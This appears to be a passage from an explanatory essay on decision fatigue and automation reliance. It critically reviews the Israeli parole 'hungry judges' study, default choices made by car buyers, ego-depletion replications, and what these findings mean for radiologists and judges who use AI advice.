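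Other research also suggests that readers spend less effort where an AI aid flags nothing. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using AI looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* found that radiologists using AI read normal chest X-rays faster, but not abnormal ones. Looking less at the rest of an image saves time, but readers risk overlooking anything the AI has missed there.

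None of these studies varied how tired the readers were, and no published experiment appears to have varied both fatigue and the accuracy of AI advice in image reading. It is therefore unknown whether the fall from 71% to 39% would be steeper at the end of a night shift. Tired readers might rely more on the AI when it flags nothing, or they might search harder because they distrust themselves, as the Berlin students seemed to do. Researchers could find out by testing radiologists before and after a day's work, as Krupinski and colleagues did with fractures, using Taib and colleagues' mixture of right and wrong advice and including a group without AI at both times.

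## Parole boards, car buyers and the theory of decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is a popular explanation when doctors order fewer tests late in the day. According to this theory, making many decisions makes people more likely to choose an easy or default option later. The theory does not depend on lost sleep, so a judge who slept well could have decision fatigue by ten in the morning, while a pilot who has watched an autopilot all night and made very few decisions might not have it.

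If the theory is right, people might rely more on automated advice as they make more decisions. That conclusion depends on three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Deciding uses up a limited mental resource (ego depletion) | People do worse on a later task after many decisions than after equally long work without them |
| People who are short of this resource choose the default | People take the default more often later in a sequence, when the order of cases is random |
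| Automated advice acts as a default | After many decisions, people check advice less and accept more of it, including wrong advice |

People could also take more defaults late in a sequence because they are bored or behind schedule, so evidence of this pattern is not necessarily evidence that deciding drains anything.

### From 65% to nearly zero

The most famous evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. Most prisoners wanted parole, and the rest wanted a change to the terms of their parole or imprisonment. Breaks for a late-morning snack and for lunch split the day into three sessions.

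Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end. After each break, the rate returned to about 65%. The gap was also large among similar prisoners. For men with a rehabilitation plan and no earlier prison terms, judges granted 52% to 63% of requests in the first three cases of a session and 9% to 27% in the last three, depending on how long the men had served.

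Danziger and colleagues regard refusal as the default because it leaves the prisoner where he is. Refusals also took less work, averaging 5.2 minutes and 47 written words, compared with 7.4 minutes and 90 words for favourable rulings. When the researchers put both the number of cases and the minutes elapsed into one analysis, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. Deciding may therefore have mattered more than the passage of time, but the two rose together so closely that their effects are hard to separate.

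The study became known for its "hungry judges", although it could not show that hunger was the cause. Every break combined food with rest, and nobody measured the judges' mood or mental state.

The fall to nearly zero also depends on late positions that few sessions reached. When Danziger and colleagues looked at the first 80% of cases in each session instead of the first 95%, the fall was about 45 percentage points rather than 65. Almost half of the "refusals" were postponements, and a judge may postpone a case to save effort or because a document is missing.

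The study's supplement describes cases that more closely resemble automated advice. About five times a day, the prosecutor and the defence brought the judge a deal they had already agreed, and the judges approved every one. Danziger and colleagues excluded these cases because the judge was not really deciding between the two sides. Approval was the easy option, as it often is when software proposes an answer. But because the judges approved every deal, the approval rate could not rise with fatigue, and nobody knows whether they should have rejected any.

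### Lawyers and the order of cases

The fall is evidence of fatigue only if the prisoners heard late in a session had cases as good as those heard early. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard challenged that assumption in the same journal in 2011, after interviewing people involved in the hearings. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) summarises their objections. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who succeeded less often, usually came last. A lawyer with several clients could choose the order of their cases and might start with the strongest.

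Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for whether the prisoner had a lawyer. But Chatziathanasiou points out that they did not say how much smaller it became. They also had data on which prison each prisoner came from for only five of the 50 days.

Newer data give a better idea of how much lawyers matter. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) covers 804 parole rulings made in the same setting in 2005, 2006 and 2008. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication. The share of prisoners released fell from about 60% to around 30% within a session. After adjustment, the chance of release fell by 1.4 percentage points with each case (95% confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 2.0).

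Prisoners in the first three cases were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two gives a difference of about three points in parole rates, while the advantage of an early hearing was up to 20 points. Lawyers therefore probably explain only a small part of the newer decline, which also appeared when the researchers analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately.

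How the cases were ordered is still unclear. In 2011, Danziger and colleagues wrote that, with rare exceptions, the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. According to officials cited by Meier and colleagues, the prison service set it at random, though traffic could change it. Only about 40% of the prisoners in Meier and colleagues' data had a lawyer, so lawyers' arrival times cannot have determined most of the order there. Practice may have differed between the two samples, but the conflicting accounts make it harder to be sure that the order was random in either.

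The newer study also followed prisoners after release. Those heard later in a session were more likely to return to prison, by about one percentage point per case. Meier and colleagues conclude that refusing parole causes reoffending. Taken literally, their estimate means that parole cut the chance of return by 64 points for prisoners whose release depended on their place in the queue. That is a very large effect for leaving prison about six months earlier, given that 42% of all the prisoners returned. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13 points upwards.

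Another explanation is that the judges refused more of the prisoners heard later because those prisoners were worse risks, in ways the judges could see but the researchers could not. The prisoners' recorded offences, sentences and behaviour did not differ reliably by position, which counts against this. Meier and colleagues calculate that hidden differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to explain the results.

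### A judge who wants to finish before lunch

A judge's planning could also produce the pattern. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) imagined a judge who never gets tired, wants to stop after an hour, and can roughly estimate how long the next case will take. If it looks too long, she leaves it until after the break. Favourable rulings take longer, so she tends to postpone the cases she will grant. Refusals then cluster before the break and favourable rulings after it, even though she would decide each case the same way at any hour.

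Glöckner simulated 10,000 cases in random order, using the average times from the original study and making 36% of them favourable. With five minutes left in a session, 12% of the favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones, so only about 13% of the cases that fit would be favourable.

Glöckner acknowledges that the simulation does not reproduce everything. Its sessions started with about 45% of rulings favourable, rather than the observed 65%. Real judges also learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared, so they may have had little to base a guess on. When Glöckner assumed no foresight, the decline disappeared. A fall of roughly 15 percentage points returned when he let neighbouring rulings resemble each other and dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done.

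The steepest simulated decline also depends on decision times varying much less than the real ones did, with a standard deviation of two minutes instead of about five. Glöckner ran another version with more varied times, and under its published settings about 25% of the cases short enough to fit would be favourable even with only seconds left. Planning alone should therefore not push the expected rate to zero.

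Meier and colleagues tested the idea on their newer data. If judges saved long cases for after the break, cases at the start of a session should have been longer, but they were not. The decline remained, though smaller, when the researchers left out either the first three or the last three cases of each session. Planning may well have exaggerated the 2011 result, but it does not seem to be the main reason for the decline in the newer rulings.

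### Car buyers who keep the standard option

Accepting a computer's recommendation is more like keeping a manufacturer's standard option than like refusing parole. In *Order in Product Customization Decisions* (2010), Levav, Heitmann and colleagues reported three field experiments with people choosing custom-made suits and cars. According to a 2008 conference abstract on the same research, with the same title, some buyers started with the features that had the most options and finished with those that had the fewest, while others went through the same features in the opposite order.

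The researchers reasoned that comparing many options is tiring and that buyers save little effort for later decisions. They therefore expected buyers who started with long lists to run short of mental capacity and accept the default even on later, easy choices. They expected little of this effect in buyers who started with short lists, even when those buyers reached the long ones.

The order did change how often people accepted the default, which in turn changed the design of the suits and the design and price of the cars. Danziger and colleagues, who cite the experiments to support their own theory, add that German car buyers accepted more defaults later in the sequence, particularly after choosing among many alternatives.

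The car-buyer study is better evidence than the parole rulings for the claim that earlier decisions affect the use of defaults. The researchers set the order of the decisions, so lawyers and lunch breaks cannot explain the result. Buyers in both groups faced the same decisions and were spending real money.

The experiments still don't show that a mental resource ran out, because a buyer who has just compared dozens of wheels might find a choice between two gear knobs too trivial to think about. Most of these choices also have no wrong answer, since a buyer may be happy with the standard gear knob. Accepting a default is therefore not the same as a commission error, and the experiments cannot show whether people late in a sequence would miss a bad recommendation.

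*Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults* (Donkers, Dellaert and colleagues, 2020) lists several reasons people accept defaults: to save effort, because they treat the default as a recommendation, and because they are reluctant to give up something that already seems to be theirs. Decision fatigue mainly concerns saving effort. But automated advice is usually an explicit recommendation, and a person who has made no other decisions that day may accept it simply because they think the computer knows better.

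Donkers and colleagues also found, in three experiments and a field study with a carmaker, that accepting a default influenced people's later choices less than actively choosing an option did. They attribute this to people thinking less about options they merely accept. If the same is true of automated advice, someone who approves 20 recommendations without much thought may learn little about when the aid is likely to be wrong. This is speculative, because the experiments concerned shopping, where people learn about their own tastes rather than a machine's errors.

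### What happened to ego depletion

The claim that deciding drains a resource comes from research on ego depletion, which compares self-control to a muscle that tires with use and recovers with rest. In a typical experiment, some participants do a task that demands self-control and others do an easier version. Everyone then does another task that demands self-control, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse.

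The evidence for this has weakened considerably. Glöckner cites a 2010 meta-analysis that found medium-sized effects. In 2013, Carter and McCullough corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, and estimated the effect at between −0.10 and 0.25 standard deviations. In 2016, Hagger and Chatzisarantis reported a replication in 23 laboratories, with 2,142 participants and a plan registered in advance. The effect was 0.04 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

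An effect of 0.04 means that a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 51% of the time. The experiment had so many participants that its result makes an effect much above 0.15 unlikely.

By contrast, Glöckner converts a fall in favourable rulings from 65% to 5% into an effect of 1.96 standard deviations. By the same conversion, an ego depletion effect of 0.04 standard deviations would lower a 65% chance of success in a parole hearing to 63%, and one of 0.25 would lower it to 54%. The psychologist Daniel Lakens, whom Chatziathanasiou quotes, rejected the parole result because of its size. If hunger affected people that much, he wrote, society "would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45".

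A defender of the theory can answer that a judge who decides cases all morning is likely to be more depleted than a volunteer after a short laboratory task, and Glöckner accepts that this is possible. But if laboratory tasks are too weak to produce depletion, they cannot support the theory either. The case for it then rests on field data, in which the effects of fatigue are hard to separate from those of scheduling and case order.

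Other field studies have had mixed results. Meier and colleagues cite research by Augenblick and Nicholson, in which voters chose the status quo more often as they worked down a long ballot. They also cite a study by Plonsky and colleagues, in which judges were less likely to grant asylum to the people they heard earlier, the opposite of the parole pattern. But those judges decided at most five cases a day, so they may not have made enough decisions to become fatigued.

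Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta found in the original parole data that judges were more likely to grant a request after granting the previous one, and Meier and colleagues found the same in their own data. This does not fit depletion well, because favourable rulings take more time and writing and so should leave a judge more drained and more likely to refuse the next request. A passing good mood could explain the pattern. Similar prisoners might also have appeared one after another, but that would cast more doubt on the assumption that the order of cases was random.

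### Effort as a cost

A rival account holds that people weigh the effort of thinking about a decision against the benefit of getting it right. If so, they may take defaults late in a sequence without having run out of any mental resource. Donkers and colleagues describe the acceptance of defaults partly in these terms. Robert Hockey's later view that fatigue is a signal steering people away from unrewarding activity fits the same account.

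A break should help under either explanation, by restoring the resource or by making work feel less unpleasant, so the return to 65% after lunch doesn't show which is right. Changing the stakes would be a better test. Suppose people review 100 recommendations and learn, just before the last ten, that they will earn a large bonus for each error they catch. If they have been saving effort, they should start checking carefully again, but if they have used up a resource, the bonus should help much less.

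The students who supervised drones became more accurate near the end without any rest, which fits saved effort better than a spent resource.

The parole rulings are also hard to explain with the effort account. Every ruling decides whether someone stays in prison, so a judge who adjusts effort to the stakes has as much reason to think carefully about the tenth case as about the first. A modest decline in favorable rulings is still plausible, because people can become less careful even in important work they do every day. A fall to almost zero is harder to explain with either account.

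### When is the computer's advice the easy option?

Even if people do take the easy option after many decisions, this will make them rely more on automation only when following its advice is easier than rejecting it.

| Situation | Easier response | What decision fatigue predicts after many decisions |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary parole request | Refuse it | More refusals |
| Choosing the features of a new car | Keep the standard option | More standard options |
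| A prompt to order a flu vaccine | Cancel the order | Less advice followed |
| A drone image with a suggested answer | Confirm the answer | More advice followed |

The theory therefore makes opposite predictions about the vaccine prompt and the drone aid. Vaccine orders fell during the day, as the theory predicts, but not necessarily because of fatigue.

The drone experiment tests more directly whether people treat automated advice as a default. The students confirmed fewer of the recommendations about tanks as the session went on. This counts against the prediction, though the students' growing experience with the aid could also explain the decline.

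### Hungry judges as an argument for AI in court

Supporters of software in the courts often cite the parole study. Chatziathanasiou gives the example of the economist Jennifer Doleac, who answered concerns about biased algorithms by pointing out that hunger and football results affect human judges. Supporters argue that hunger doesn't affect software, so its advice could make rulings more consistent.

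Chatziathanasiou objects that the evidence is too weak for this purpose, and that exaggerating judges' failings can damage trust in the courts. Software can introduce biases of its own, and judges may trust it too much. Warnings intended to prevent this have had only a limited effect.

The argument also has a problem if the parole study is right, because most proposals leave the judge responsible for catching the software's mistakes. A judge who is too tired to consider a prisoner's request properly is unlikely to examine a risk score carefully. The software would then have to be reliable enough to need little supervision late in a session, which is a much stronger requirement than being less biased than a tired judge.

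Whether a tired judge would follow the software may depend on who writes the ruling. Suppose the software recommends release in the last case before lunch. If the judge writes the ruling and a refusal still takes half as many words as a release, a judge who wants to save effort might refuse parole despite the recommendation. If the software also drafts the ruling, agreeing is quickest, and the same judge might sign a recommendation that a closer look at the file would have shown to be wrong.
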